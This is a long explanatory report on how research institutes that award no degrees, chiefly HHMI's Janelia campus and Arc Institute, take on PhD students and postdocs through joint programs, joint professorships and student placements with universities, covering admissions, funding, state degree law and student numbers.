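# How Research Institutes Without Degree Programs Train Graduate Students and Postdocs

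## Why a research institute without degrees needs a university

Standalone research institutes are legally and financially separate from any university, and most award no degrees. This complicates recruiting young researchers, who do much of the daily work in American science. An institute can hire postdocs much as any employer hires staff. Postdocs already have a doctorate and work for a few years in a temporary post under a principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads a lab. PhD students are still earning their doctorate and have to belong to a university, so an institute that wants them must first find a university willing to share them.

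Two biomedical institutes have partnered with universities in different ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research, opened the Janelia Farm Research Campus in Ashburn, Virginia, in 2006. It planned labs of two to six people, funded entirely by HHMI, to work on long-term, risky problems. At the opening, HHMI announced a graduate program with the universities of Cambridge and Chicago. Arc Institute started in Palo Alto, California, in 2021 with more than $650 million from donors, and gives its lead scientists renewable eight-year terms. It said at its launch that these scientists could hold faculty posts at Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, or the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and that graduate students from the three universities could do their PhDs in its labs.

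### From admission to degree

An American science student usually applies to a doctoral program rather than to a particular scientist. Stanford Biosciences, which groups 14 PhD programs in the life sciences, tells applicants that they don't need a supervisor beforehand. Students spend the first year on coursework and rotations, which are trial periods in different labs. They usually do two to four rotations, which last eight to ten weeks on average, according to Stanford's *Getting Started* page.

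The student then picks a thesis lab, sometimes as early as April of the first year. Stanford Biosciences' *PhD Academic Milestones* calls this "the most important choice you will make in graduate school". In the genetics program, a faculty member must agree first to the rotation and then to the thesis work, according to Stanford's *Ph.D. Program* page. Genetics students do at least one rotation with the department's own faculty and may do the rest with any biosciences faculty member. A scientist at an outside institute who has no faculty post is in neither group, so first-year students will not normally rotate through that scientist's lab and are unlikely to choose it.

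Around the second year, the student takes a qualifying exam, which involves writing a research proposal and defending it orally before several faculty members. Passing it makes the student a doctoral candidate. After that, nearly all the work is research. In the genetics program, this stage lasts about four years, and the program expects at least one paper with the student as first author. A thesis committee of faculty members follows the student's progress, meeting once a year at first and more often toward the end. Finally, the student submits a dissertation, gives a public seminar and takes a closed oral exam.

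The cost of supporting a graduate student shifts from the program to the student's mentor partway through training. At UCSF, the biomedical sciences program pays for at least the first 24 months from training grants, fellowships and its own funds. From about September of the third year, according to UCSF's *Student Funding* page, the student's PI must cover the stipend and fees, plus non-resident tuition for a student from abroad. A fellowship reduces the amount the PI owes. The shift comes sooner in the biomedical graduate school described on University of Maine's *Stipend* page, where the program pays only for the rotation year and the mentor covers stipend, tuition, fees and half the health insurance from the second year. At the University of Oregon, many fourth-year students are supported by their thesis lab or a teaching post, according to University of Oregon's *Student Timeline and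 Funding*.

Stipends vary widely. Maine's minimum stipend is about $31,300 a year, and UCSF's was $50,203 in 2024–25. For 2026–27, Stanford Biosciences' *What is included in the offer of admission?* lists $58,460, plus tuition and health and dental insurance. A university PI has to pay these costs from research grants. An institute with its own endowment or donors can pay them without applying for outside funding, and it would take over when the student has finished most courses and exams and can spend whole days in the lab.

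### What only a university can supply

A research institute needs legal authority to award degrees, which the states control in the United States. In Virginia, where Janelia is located, § 23.1-219 of the Code of Virginia, *Council certification; requirements and prohibitions*, bars a school from enrolling students, offering degrees or teaching courses for degree credit unless the state's higher education council certifies it or finds it exempt. Institutions of higher education under the same article must also be fully accredited by a federally recognized agency. Breaking these rules is a Class 1 misdemeanor under § 23.1-228, *Violations; penalties; remedies*. New York requires every degree-granting institution with a physical presence in the state to get authorization from its Board of Regents, according to the New York State Education Department's *Authorization and Accreditation* page.

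In California, where Arc Institute is based, an unaccredited institution can get provisional approval for at most two degree programs if it has a plan to win full accreditation within five years, according to *Accreditation Related Statutes and Regulations* from the state's Bureau for Private Postsecondary Education. Its first students would have to enroll knowing that the approval might lapse. An institute that wants a handful of students next year will find it far easier to work with a university that can already grant degrees than to get that authority itself.

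An institute also cannot register students, and their funding and degrees can depend on registration. Stanford's biosciences students keep their stipend and insurance only while they are enrolled and in good standing. The UCSF Academic Senate's *Appendix II Regulations & Procedures of the Graduate Council* requires at least six quarters of academic residence for a doctorate. A student who spends five years in an institute's lab therefore remains a university student throughout, and someone has to pay the university for that enrollment.

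No state law in these examples bars an institute scientist from supervising a thesis, but universities have their own rules about who may approve one. Stanford's *4.8.1 Doctoral Degrees, Dissertations & Dissertation Reading Committees* requires the principal dissertation advisor to belong to the Academic Council, which is broadly the university's professors. An outsider can be a co-advisor alongside a council member, and outsiders may fill one seat on a dissertation committee of three or four, or two seats on a committee of five. UC San Diego lets students add committee members from industry or other universities, but only beyond the four it requires.

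Stanford's stated reason is that the student needs someone inside the degree program who has a major part in the thesis. The rule also applies to professors who leave Stanford. One who takes a full-time institute post can keep working with a student only as co-advisor, and the student needs a new principal advisor. A joint appointment, in which one scientist holds both an institute post and a faculty position, solves the problem if the faculty position carries the right to supervise, which a courtesy title might not.

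### What an institute can do alone

That leaves the institute to provide most of what a PhD student needs day to day: bench space, equipment, a salary, a project, and a PI nearby. The clearest example is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's biomedical research agency, which divides the work with universities in the same way a private institute does. Doctoral students do all or part of their dissertation research in NIH labs while they remain full-time students elsewhere. NIH's *Graduate Partnerships Program (GPP)* calls these arrangements individual and institutional partnerships. In an institutional partnership, NIH has a standing agreement with a university program, and students apply to the partnership from the start.

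Individual partnerships have no central selection process and no deadline. The student gets permission from the home university, writes to NIH scientists until one offers a place, and then completes a form and a memorandum of understanding. Stays run from six months to several years. According to NIH's *Graduate Partnerships Program Individual Partnerships* page, more than 100 universities have sent students this way. The student still has to meet every academic requirement of the home program.

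The institute and the university also split the costs. In the typical arrangement NIH described on a 2009 web page, the host scientist paid the student's stipend and health insurance, and the university covered tuition. Most of these students arrived after finishing their courses and major exams, when many universities charge less tuition. NIH now requires its own stipend scale even for students funded by a university fellowship, which keeps students in the same lab on the same scale.

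An institute does not need a university to take on postdocs. The National Science Foundation (2007) and NIH agreed to define a postdoc as someone with a doctorate who is in a temporary, fixed period of mentored training toward a chosen career. The definition does not mention a university, courses or an exam. Even at a university, hiring a postdoc is mostly between the postdoc and the PI. Columbia's *Definition of a Postdoc* describes an offer letter from the PI who will be the mentor, with salary and benefits that depend on the funding source. An institute can offer postdocs the same kind of letter. Training is harder to guarantee, because no committee checks on a postdoc as one does on a PhD student.

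### Why institutes want students anyway

An institute could hire only postdocs, since they are much simpler to take on. Neither HHMI nor Arc Institute explained in its launch announcement why it also wanted graduate students, so the case for them rests more on how labs work than on data.

The most obvious reason is labor. A student who joins a lab after rotations brings about four years of research on one project, at a stipend set in advance by the university's pay scale. Students also bring ideas from outside. They have recently taken courses and worked in several labs, and their thesis committees give a few university professors a reason to examine the institute's results closely each year. These outside ideas are useful at a place like Janelia, which HHMI built for collaboration across disciplines.

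NIH tells applicants that some of its institutional partnerships require the student to set up a collaboration between an NIH scientist and a university scientist. But many students in individual partnerships heard of the openings through work their university mentor was already doing with someone at NIH, according to NIH's 2013 page *GPP Individual Partnership*. An institute without ties to a university's faculty may therefore struggle to attract that university's students, even after the contracts are in place.

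The last reason is recruitment. By the time students graduate, the institute has watched them work for years, which is better evidence than any interview, and it can offer the best of them jobs. How much an institute values these benefits depends on its design. For example, a Janelia group leader (the campus's name for a PI) with at most six people in the lab has room for very few students.

### The affiliation agreement

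Affiliation agreements between institutes and universities govern these arrangements, setting out the status of shared staff and students and the terms for money and intellectual property. According to UCSF, they usually allow use of the university's name, facilities or people in return for specified benefits, and often serve as an "umbrella" for narrower contracts. UCSF's affiliates include HHMI and the Gladstone Institutes, a biomedical research organization in San Francisco.

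UCSF's written policy shows what a university wants in the document. An institutional agreement there must settle:

- what each side expects of the other, and who is liable for what, in research, teaching and patient care;
- which services the university provides, at what level, and how the institute pays for them (it must cover the full cost, either as a share of overhead or service by service);
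- patents, licenses and copyright, and the rules on publication;
- insurance, and who compensates whom if something goes wrong;
- personnel matters and the use of the university's name;
- a formal review at least every five years.

UCSF also keeps the right to audit an affiliate's records, and it expects affiliates to have a record of achievement in their field. A newly opened institute has no such record, so it would presumably have to cite the past work of its founders and first scientists.

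A department or school drafts the proposal for an agreement, and its chair and dean approve it. The Executive Vice Chancellor, a senior campus officer, then negotiates the terms, while a faculty committee judges the academic merit and the finance office checks the business side. The process is simpler for an agreement that covers only training, which a dean can approve if the partner is in the United States.

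UCSF (2023) adopted a memorandum that gives the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, ten business days to comment on any new agreement with a private research institute that affects faculty or student status. The Chancellor then decides, and the faculty cannot veto the decision.

### The main routes

Some routes work without an agreement on this scale. In a joint PhD program, the institute and a university run the doctoral program together. In a joint appointment, an institute scientist also holds a university faculty post and brings in students through it. Student-by-student placements are arranged for one student at a time, like NIH's individual partnerships. A mentored fellowship is a paid research placement of some months under an experienced researcher and does not lead to a degree.

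| Route | Who admits | Who employs or pays | Who supervises | Who awards the degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint PhD program | The university, often with the institute helping to select | Institute, university or both, as the agreement provides | An institute PI, with university faculty on the thesis committee | The university |
| Joint appointment | The university | The institute usually pays the PI; the agreement settles who pays the student | The PI, as a member of the university's faculty | The university |
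| Student-by-student placement | The university; an institute PI then offers a place | Typically the institute pays the stipend and the university covers tuition | An institute PI day to day, a university advisor formally | The university |
| Direct hiring of postdocs | Nobody; a PI makes a job offer | The institute | An institute PI | Nobody; the postdoc already has a doctorate |
| Mentored fellowship | The fellowship program | The program or the host institute | An experienced researcher | Nobody |
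| Own graduate school | The institute | The institute, helped by any outside fellowships | The institute's own faculty | The institute, once it has degree-granting authority |

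## Janelia: a small joint PhD program with a partner university

In 2005, a year before Janelia opened, HHMI announced partnerships with the University of Chicago and the University of Cambridge to run a joint PhD program. HHMI said it wanted only a small number of students, and the program has stayed small. Janelia lists 28 people who have earned PhDs through it since the first class started in 2007. Chicago and Cambridge have since dropped out, and Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore now awards all the degrees.

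### The first program, with Chicago and Cambridge

In the 2005 announcement, Kevin Moses, then Janelia's associate director for science and training, said that PhD students "often provide a unique perspective" and start collaborations in unexpected directions. HHMI also expected small labs to mentor students well. When it opened the campus, HHMI left out Moses's reason for having students.

Applicants for the first class had to propose a research project that fit the work of a particular Janelia lab. They applied by December 15, 2006, and HHMI also took referrals from the scientists it funds at universities. Group leaders and professors from both universities interviewed candidates together at a four-day symposium at Janelia in March 2007. Successful candidates had until April 15 to accept and could choose between a Chicago and a Cambridge degree.

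An offer covered both a university and a specific lab, so these students had a supervisor before they started, rather than choosing one after rotations. Early matching suited Janelia because a student taking courses in Chicago would never meet its group leaders by chance. But the student and group leader had to commit to each other for years based on a written proposal and a few days of interviews.

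Students generally spent the first year at the university, where they took courses or worked on joint research projects, and the next three or four years at Janelia. Each student had two advisors, a Janelia group leader and a university faculty member, who drew up an education plan with the student and reviewed progress every year. At Chicago, a new interdisciplinary training program ran the partnership and awarded a PhD in biology. The program's head, Harinder Singh, was an HHMI investigator, one of about 300 scientists at universities and other institutions whose labs HHMI funds. His tie to HHMI probably made the agreement easier to reach.

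HHMI paid students' academic costs for the whole program, their health insurance, and a stipend of $30,000 a year or the British equivalent. Neither the university nor the group leader had to find grant money for a student.

### From three universities to one

Janelia later added a third partner, the neuroscience department at Johns Hopkins. Janelia's *Joint Graduate Program Alumni* gives the university, lab and graduation year of each student, which makes it possible to follow the change:

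| Graduation years | Cambridge | Chicago | Johns Hopkins | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–2015 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2016–2019 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| 2020–2023 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All years | 17 | 5 | 6 | 28 |

(The one early Hopkins degree, dated 2012, may be a misprint, since the next came in 2017.)

The last Chicago degree on the list dates from 2019 and the last Cambridge degree from 2021. If those students took the expected four to five years, the Chicago student started around 2014 or 2015 and the Cambridge student around 2016 or 2017. When Janelia announced a second program with Hopkins in October 2023, the only existing joint program it mentioned was the Hopkins neuroscience program.

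Neither HHMI nor the two universities seem to have explained publicly why these routes closed. Distance is a plausible reason. Baltimore is within a two-hour drive of Janelia, so a Hopkins student can try out a Janelia lab for a summer, go back for a committee meeting and keep in touch with classmates. Chicago is about 600 miles away and Cambridge is across an ocean. But distance can't be the only reason, because Cambridge, the farthest of the three, produced more graduates than the other two combined.

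### The two programs with Johns Hopkins

Students can now join a Janelia lab through Hopkins's neuroscience program or its Cross Disciplinary Graduate Program in Biomedical Sciences (XDBio). Hopkins decides whom to admit to both.

Neuroscience applicants apply only to Hopkins. Those interested in Janelia name one to four group leaders there in their statement and explain why they want to work with them. Janelia interviews selected candidates during their recruitment visit to Hopkins, although Hopkins expects to hold its 2027 interviews online. Admitted students spend their first year taking courses and doing rotations in Baltimore, then do a summer rotation at Janelia. They can then do their thesis at either Janelia or Hopkins.

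Hopkins neuroscience students who showed no interest in Janelia when they applied can still join later. They contact a group leader, arrange a summer rotation at the end of the first year, and move if they, the advisors and the program directors all agree.

This arrangement is better for students than the 2007 program because they can work in a lab before they commit to it. It is riskier for Janelia because a student who names three Janelia group leaders in an application can spend a year in Baltimore and decide to join a lab there instead.

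XDBio is newer to Janelia. Hopkins started it in 2019 for students whose interests cross disciplines, and each student designs a personal curriculum with an advisory committee. Janelia joined for students starting in 2024 and said the program would extend graduate training to all four of Janelia's research areas: cognitive neuroscience, cell physiology, computation and theory, and molecular tools and imaging (Janelia, 2023). XDBio students who choose a Janelia lab also spend their first year at Hopkins and the rest at Janelia.

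In both programs, a student at Janelia has a research mentor there and a second mentor at Hopkins. In the biomedical sciences program, the Hopkins mentor chairs the thesis committee, according to Janelia's *Cross Disciplinary Graduate Program in Biomedical Sciences (XDBio)*. The Hopkins mentor typically does so in the neuroscience program too, though Janelia's *Joint Graduate Program in Neuroscience* suggests this is not required. Having a Hopkins professor as chair gives the university some control over a thesis that the Janelia mentor supervises day to day.

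Hopkins also handles most of the formalities. It sponsors visas for foreign students, sets the course requirements and hosts the thesis defense. Neuroscience students must take an ethics course, several courses in neural cognition and six electives, but they can meet the journal club and seminar requirements while living at Janelia.

Janelia says the student's lab and the graduate program share the cost. Under the 2023–24 terms, first-year students got the same stipend as other first-year Hopkins students, benefits from Hopkins, and free housing at Janelia during rotations. After moving to Janelia, they got a separate Janelia stipend, health insurance and travel to conferences. Hopkins medical school's minimum stipend for PhD students is $52,000 in 2026–27, under a contract with their union.

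HHMI's *Grants Fellowships and Awards* bars Janelia researchers from accepting fellowships from government agencies, including NIH and the National Science Foundation. Hopkins directs its neuroscience applicants to fellowships from those agencies. If HHMI applies the rule to graduate students, a student who won one would have to give it up to work at Janelia. The student would still get a stipend, but would lose the honor and funding that doesn't depend on the lab.

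### How many students Janelia has had

The best count of Janelia's trainees dates from early 2019, when Gerald Rubin was Janelia's director and Erin O'Shea was HHMI's president. Their paper, *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, reported that 190 people worked in the campus's 41 labs. Of these, 50% were postdocs, 40% were scientific staff and 10% were PhD students.

That comes to about 95 postdocs, 76 staff and 19 students. There were five postdocs for every student, and fewer than one student for every two labs. There were hardly any trainees outside the labs, because staff scientists made up almost all of Janelia's project teams and shared facilities.

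Rubin and O'Shea also counted 23 PhDs awarded to date for research at Janelia, close to the 22 on the alumni list through 2018. These counts also fit the figure of 19 students on campus. If each student spends about four years at Janelia, 19 students should produce about five graduates a year, and the list has five in 2015 and six each in 2017 and 2018.

Few labs trained more than one student. The 28 graduates on the list worked in 23 labs, counting only the first lab named for each graduate. Michael Reiser's fly vision lab had three graduates, three other labs had two each, and the remaining 19 had one each. A student at Janelia could therefore expect to be the only PhD student in the lab, working alongside postdocs and staff.

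The list has only six graduates after 2018 and none after 2023. Janelia may have been slow to update it, but a real drop in graduates would make sense if Cambridge and Chicago stopped sending students in the mid-2010s and Hopkins didn't send enough to replace them.

Neither Janelia nor Hopkins publishes the number of students now at Janelia, but Hopkins publishes admissions figures for each program as a whole. Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience Training Program (NTP)* reports that the program admitted 6 of 724 applicants in 2026 and had 118 students. The school's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Cross Disciplinary Graduate Program* reports that XDBio admitted 4 of 214 applicants and had 27 students. Janelia could therefore get at most ten new students from the 2026 class. The real number is probably a handful at most, because most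 neuroscience students work in Baltimore.

The same figures suggest that Hopkins has cut its intake. Neuroscience students there take 5.9 years on average, so a program of 118 needs about 20 new students a year to stay the same size. It admitted 6 in 2026 and, according to Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience*, 8 in 2025. This is a serious weakness of the joint program for an institute, because Janelia can't have more students than its partner is willing to admit, no matter how many it could fund.

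### Why the number stayed small

Money does not explain the program's small size. Around the time the campus opened, Rubin told Harvard Magazine that each group leader got about a million dollars a year in research funding ("The Janelia Experiment"). A $30,000 stipend was about 3% of that. Tuition and insurance would have added to the cost, but most labs could presumably still have afforded a student.

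The labs lacked room because of the six-person limit. Rubin argued for the limit on the grounds that people have meaningful interactions with at most about 20 others, so members of a 20-person lab would have no reason to talk to neighboring labs. HHMI had studied Bell Labs in the United States and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, and Janelia adopted their small groups and their expectation that leaders do experiments themselves. In 2019 the average Janelia lab had 4.6 members. If that figure leaves out the group leader, as the percentages suggest, the average lab was close to full.

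In a lab like this, a student takes a place that could go to a postdoc. Many group leaders would pick the postdoc, who has no coursework and can stay for up to five years, about as long as a student. The choice matters even more to a scientist starting a first lab. According to Rubin and O'Shea, that scientist gets funds for just two lab members, so a student would take up half the places.

The cap, however, limits only the total number of people, not the mix of students, postdocs and staff. In 2019, Janelia could have had one student in every lab, or 41 in all, by converting 22 postdoc or staff positions to student positions, without making its labs any larger. So the five-to-one ratio of postdocs to students must have other causes.

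The program is small partly because of the kind of work Janelia wants done. Rubin and O'Shea wrote that staff scientists suit collaborative, risky, long-term projects better than students and postdocs do, because staff careers reward such work. A PhD student has about five years to produce a thesis that is recognizably the student's own, which is hard to do on a project in which ten people from four labs spend a decade building a microscope.

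Distance also makes it harder for Janelia to recruit graduate students, though HHMI chose it deliberately. Rubin and O'Shea list geographical separation among the central features of Janelia's culture because it insulates the campus from "the dominant academic culture". The campus is on the Potomac River, 55 kilometers upstream from Washington. Group leaders have no teaching duties and belong to no department, which leaves them time for lab work, but it also means they don't teach the first-year students they would need to recruit. Visitors and conferences reduce some of the isolation, but conferences mostly bring in scientists who have already chosen a lab.

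Limited terms for group leaders probably also limit the number of students. Under the rules that Rubin and O'Shea described, a new group leader gets five years, and another five after passing a review. A Hopkins neuroscience student who takes the average 5.9 years spends nearly five of them at Janelia, so only a student who arrives at the very start of a group leader's first term can expect to finish before it ends. Senior group leaders have seven-year terms that Janelia can renew once, which gives students more time.

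Students are also affected by how long Janelia keeps a research area open. In 2019 Janelia planned to give each new area 15 years. *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Janelia decided to close two programs and phase out research on rodents. The closing labs have about three years to wrap up. That is enough time for a student in the middle of a thesis, but not for one who has just arrived from Baltimore with nearly five years to go.

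Most of these causes were decisions HHMI made for reasons that had little to do with students: the cap on lab size, group leaders who do research themselves, limited terms and the remote site. HHMI also set out to build something unlike the best existing institutes. Rubin told Harvard Magazine that his "nightmare failure scenario" was to hear in 20 years that HHMI had created another Whitehead or Salk, two independent biomedical institutes where it already funded scientists.

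Other limits followed from Janelia's inability to grant degrees. It had to find a partner, accept the partner's admissions decisions and course requirements, and give up its students for the first year. If HHMI had chosen a site next to a university, that first year would have been much less of a barrier, because students could have taken courses in the morning and worked at Janelia in the afternoon.

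### Shorter stays

Some students do research at Janelia without enrolling in a joint program. By 2019, 12 visiting graduate or medical students had spent a year or more there, about half as many as had earned PhDs through the partner universities. Like NIH's individual partnerships, these visits bring in students from universities without a standing program.

Undergraduates can spend the summer at Janelia. In 2026, those HHMI placed there through its Cech Fellows program received $12,000 and free housing, and could apply without research experience. Janelia says it also takes a small number of local high school students for eight weeks in the summer.

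A summer visit can lead to a PhD. Javier Valdes Aleman, a biotechnology student from Mexico, came to Janelia as a summer undergraduate and was offered a job that summer as a lab technician. He later joined the joint program with Cambridge, by which time scientists at Janelia had already seen his work. He earned his doctorate in 2018 with a thesis on how nerve cells in fruit flies connect. It is unclear how often this happens, but an institute far from any partner university has good reason to recruit PhD students through its summer programs.

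### What Janelia gave up and what it got

The clearest drawback is that the program trains few students. Hopkins's neuroscience program is large enough to graduate about 20 students a year and would match the 28 on Janelia's list in less than two years. Janelia's group leaders have also had little chance to shape a graduate curriculum or to meet students who are still deciding what to work on. Most labs have had at most one student at a time, so students have had few nearby peers at the same stage.

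In return, Janelia's group leaders kept doing experiments themselves. Because the program is small and Hopkins handles admissions, visas, courses and exams, Janelia also needs little administration of its own. Janelia tells applicants that it keeps both programs "intentionally small" so that it can meet each student's needs. That is partly a recruiting pitch, but it is plausible for a lab where the PI does experiments and supervises four or five people. Students also work directly with the people who build Janelia's microscopes, sensors and software, which few university departments could offer.

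Having few students also makes it easier for Janelia to change direction. Closing a research program strands every student whose thesis depends on it, and the university that admitted them must still help them finish their degrees. With perhaps one student in every second or third lab, Janelia and Hopkins can work out a solution for each student. A decision like the one in 2026 would be much harder to carry out on a campus with several students in every lab.

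## Arc Institute: joint professorships that bring university students

Arc Institute brings in PhD students through joint professorships rather than a joint PhD program like Janelia's. Its Core Investigators, the PIs who run its main labs, also hold faculty posts at Stanford, UC Berkeley or UCSF. PhD students at those universities can join a Core Investigator's lab much as they would any other professor's. They do their research in Arc's building in Palo Alto and get their degree from the university.

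### How a student gets to an Arc lab

Arc first hires a Core Investigator for a renewable eight-year term. Arc is the employer and pays for the lab. According to Arc Institute's *Arc's Scientific Community*, each Core Investigator gets a guaranteed annual budget that can support a lab of up to 18 people, three times Janelia's limit.

A university then gives the scientist a faculty post, or lets the scientist keep an existing one, and Arc has no say in the decision. According to Arc Institute's *Building Arc's scientific community*, Arc had four Core Investigators in late 2022, all with faculty posts, and told applicants that similar posts were possible "at the discretion of the universities". If a university refused, the scientist could presumably still run an Arc lab with postdocs and staff, but would have trouble taking on PhD students.

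A faculty post allows an Arc scientist to take rotation students and serve as their principal thesis advisor. Felix Horns, for example, is both a Core Investigator at Arc and an assistant professor of genetics at Stanford. A genetics student can therefore apply to Stanford as usual, rotate in the Horns lab, and stay there for the thesis without needing a second advisor on campus.

The student moves to Palo Alto to do the research but remains a student of the university. When the three universities joined Arc in 2021, they did not announce a quota, a separate application or a special curriculum for these students.

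Arc has access to students from three universities, but each lab probably draws most of its students from its Core Investigator's university. A Stanford student who wanted to work for a UCSF professor at Arc, for example, would still need a principal advisor at Stanford.

Arc's long terms suit PhD students better than Janelia's five-year first terms. A student could join as late as the third year of a Core Investigator's first term and still graduate before the term ends.

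### A joint search with Stanford

Arc and a university department can look for a new professor together, which Arc calls a coordinated search. Stanford's Department of Bioengineering advertised one on the Association Trends job board on November 7, 2025. The person hired would be a tenured associate or full professor at Stanford and a Core Investigator at Arc, working in immunology, neuroscience or computational science.

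Candidates must apply to both Stanford and Arc. Each runs its own search with its own committee, and both committees must approve a candidate. Stanford asks for a cover letter, a résumé, three to five references, and up to five pages on research and teaching plans. It encourages candidates to describe courses they would like to teach.

The new professor has the same duties as an ordinary Stanford professor. Stanford requires a strong commitment to teaching and expects the professor to teach undergraduate and graduate courses. It also expects the professor "to build and lead a team of graduate students in Ph.D. research".

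Arc Institute's advertisement for the post describes Arc as the employer, with full funding and lab space in Palo Alto, and gives the scientist all the rights of the bioengineering faculty. Stanford's advertisement lists a nine-month salary of $162,325 to $255,672, depending on rank, so it is unclear what each institution would pay. Arc does pay its Core Investigators, and its 2024 tax filing lists pay for five of them, from about $246,000 to $489,000. ProPublica's *Arc Research Institute* summarizes the filing under the name Arc uses for tax purposes.

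The bioengineering search has been slow. Arc said in 2024 that the search would begin soon, and in fall 2025 that it was still going on. In November 2026, Arc listed the same nine Core Investigators as a year earlier.

Other coordinated searches have gone better. Those with Stanford's genetics and pathology departments brought in Horns and Christoph Thaiss in 2024. Vanderbilt's *Available positions at Arc Institute, Palo Alto, CA* describes the genetics post as a tenure-line position open to scientists of any rank. Arc then opened a search with UCSF's neurology department, which probably led to the hiring of John Pluvinage, who joined Arc in October 2025 as an incoming assistant professor in that department.

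All three became, or were due to become, assistant professors. The bioengineering search may be harder because it is for a senior scientist, who would usually have to leave a tenured post, move a lab and satisfy two committees. But Arc has not explained the delay, and one unfilled post is weak evidence.

Arc Institute and a university can also make their halves of a joint appointment at different times. When Arc announced Thaiss as a Core Investigator, Thaiss was still "being recommended for appointment" in pathology at Stanford, and Arc expected that post to start in January 2025. Two other scientists in the same announcement, whom Arc was funding through a different program, were also waiting for posts in that department.

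### Professors who move their labs to Arc

Arc can also recruit people who are already professors at its partner universities. Hani Goodarzi joined UCSF's faculty in 2016 and studies cancer and neurodegeneration, partly with machine learning. Gadye (2023) reported in *From AI to Cancer, Arc Institute Supports Curiosity-Driven Science at UCSF* that Arc named him a Core Investigator in 2023 and that he arranged to move his lab to Palo Alto while keeping his UCSF post.

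Recruiting a professor the university already employs is simpler than a coordinated search. The university has already given the professor the right to supervise students, so it only has to agree to the move. The professor may also bring PhD students who are partway through their theses and can stay enrolled at the university.

Arc Institute runs a year-round search open only to current faculty, of any rank, at its three partner universities. A professor elsewhere who wants to join Arc and supervise PhD students must therefore get a faculty post at one of the three, usually through a coordinated search.

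Arc's nine Core Investigators come from the three universities in very different numbers:

| Core Investigator | University and field | How they came to Arc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patrick Hsu | UC Berkeley, bioengineering | Co-founder, already on the faculty |
| Silvana Konermann | Stanford, biochemistry | Co-founder, already on the faculty |
| Lingyin Li | Stanford, biochemistry | One of the first four Core Investigators |
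| Luke Gilbert | UCSF, cellular and molecular pharmacology | One of the first four Core Investigators |
| Hani Goodarzi | UCSF, biochemistry and biophysics | Moved an existing lab |
| Isha Jain | UCSF, biochemistry and biophysics | Already on the faculty; also at the Gladstone Institutes |
| Felix Horns | Stanford, genetics | Coordinated search |
| Christoph Thaiss | Stanford, pathology (pending when Arc announced it) | Coordinated search |
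| John Pluvinage | UCSF, neurology | Probably a coordinated search |

Stanford and UCSF each have four of Arc's joint professors, while Berkeley has only Hsu, one of Arc's founders. Arc has not announced a coordinated search with any Berkeley department. Berkeley's PhD students therefore have far fewer natural routes into Arc than those at Stanford or UCSF.

### How many PhD students work at Arc

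Neither Arc nor its partner universities seem to publish the number of Arc's PhD students, which makes it hard to compare Arc with Janelia.

Lab sizes allow a very rough estimate of how many PhD students Arc has. Core Investigators typically have 8 to 18 lab members, according to Grantable's *Arc Core Investigator Program*, so nine such labs would have between 72 and 162 people. Arc would have about 7 to 16 PhD students if they made up 10% of that total, as at Janelia in 2019, and 24 to 54 if they made up a third. This is a guess, but the true share is probably higher than Janelia's because Arc's PIs teach in PhD programs and can meet students in their first year.

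Arc's grants to Stanford are further evidence, though they are hard to interpret. Arc gave $819,000 for "University Fellowships" in 2022, $3.48 million in 2023 and $3.79 million in 2024. Kindora's *Arc Research Institute* lists the amounts, and Grantable's *Arc Research Institute* gives the tax years. At Stanford's 2026–27 stipend of $58,460, the 2024 grant would pay for about 65 students for a year, or fewer if it also covered tuition and insurance.

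Sixty-five students would be too many for Arc's own Stanford labs, because Arc had only two Core Investigators there for most of 2024. Some of the money probably covered other costs, later years, or students working elsewhere at Stanford. The grants show that Arc spends millions of dollars on fellowships at Stanford, but not how many students work in Palo Alto.

### The office that deals with three universities

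Unlike Janelia, which leaves most student administration to Johns Hopkins, Arc has to follow the rules of three universities, so it has a University Relations and Academic Affairs team. Arc had someone running university relations by 2022, its first full year. In 2024 it paid the head of the team, who is also Arc's compliance officer, about $344,000, more than it paid four of the five Core Investigators in the same tax filing.

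Much of the work is routine. According to Arc Institute's *Academic Affairs Coordinator*, a job advertisement from Arc's early years, the coordinator:

- keeps student and faculty records, and manages fellowships, grants and payments;
- collects information from new students, talks to their mentors and helps run their onboarding;
- works out which rules apply, at Arc or at the university, when a student or professor has a problem;
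- deals with the universities on students' progress, money and coordinated searches;
- supports monthly student socials, seminars, retreats and professional development for trainees.

The socials make sense for students who have left their classmates on campus. The rest of the list is work that someone still has to do after both sides sign a joint appointment. For example, a student in Goodarzi's lab and one in Horns's lab may work in the same building but have different stipends, exam dates and committee rules.

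Arc's office has grown with the institute, which now has more than 300 people in Palo Alto. Arc's job posting *Program Manager, University Relations & Academic Affairs* advertised a salary of $117,000 to $145,000 a year for someone to help run its programs for university faculty, bring in new faculty and develop its strategy toward the universities.

The program manager also helps run the Arc Biosciences Fellowship, which Arc does not seem to have explained publicly. The name resembles that of Stanford Biosciences, so the fellowship could be what Arc's "University Fellowships" grants pay for. It could equally be something else, such as an award for students at all three universities.

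### Why the universities agreed

When the partnership began in December 2021, the universities' leaders talked mostly about research. Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, welcomed "close collaboration among some of our best scientists across the Bay Area". Lloyd Minor, the dean of its medical school, saw a chance to expand the life sciences at Stanford. The aim was to give several medical school faculty members more research freedom and new career paths, according to Stanford University's *Stanford collaboration with Arc Institute aims to expand academic, research and funding*. Medical school faculty were the first at Stanford eligible to become Core Investigators.

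Berkeley's chancellor, Carol Christ, described the institute as the kind of public-private partnership that speeds up breakthroughs in the life sciences, according to Arc Institute. UCSF's chancellor, Sam Hawgood, expected the partnership to move ideas from the lab into companies and clinics.

None of these leaders gave money as a reason, at least in the announcements, but it must have helped. A university that hires through a coordinated search gets a professor who teaches its students and whose lab someone else pays for. When an existing professor moves to Arc, the department may get lab space back without losing a colleague. Arc also gives the universities money directly. Its grants from 2022 to 2024, as Kindora lists them, came to about $20.7 million:

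| Purpose | Stanford | UCSF | UC Berkeley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University Fellowships | $8.10 million | – | – |
| Endowed professorship in prostate cancer | – | $8.00 million | – |
| Innovation Investigators | $1.33 million | $1.27 million | $0.61 million |
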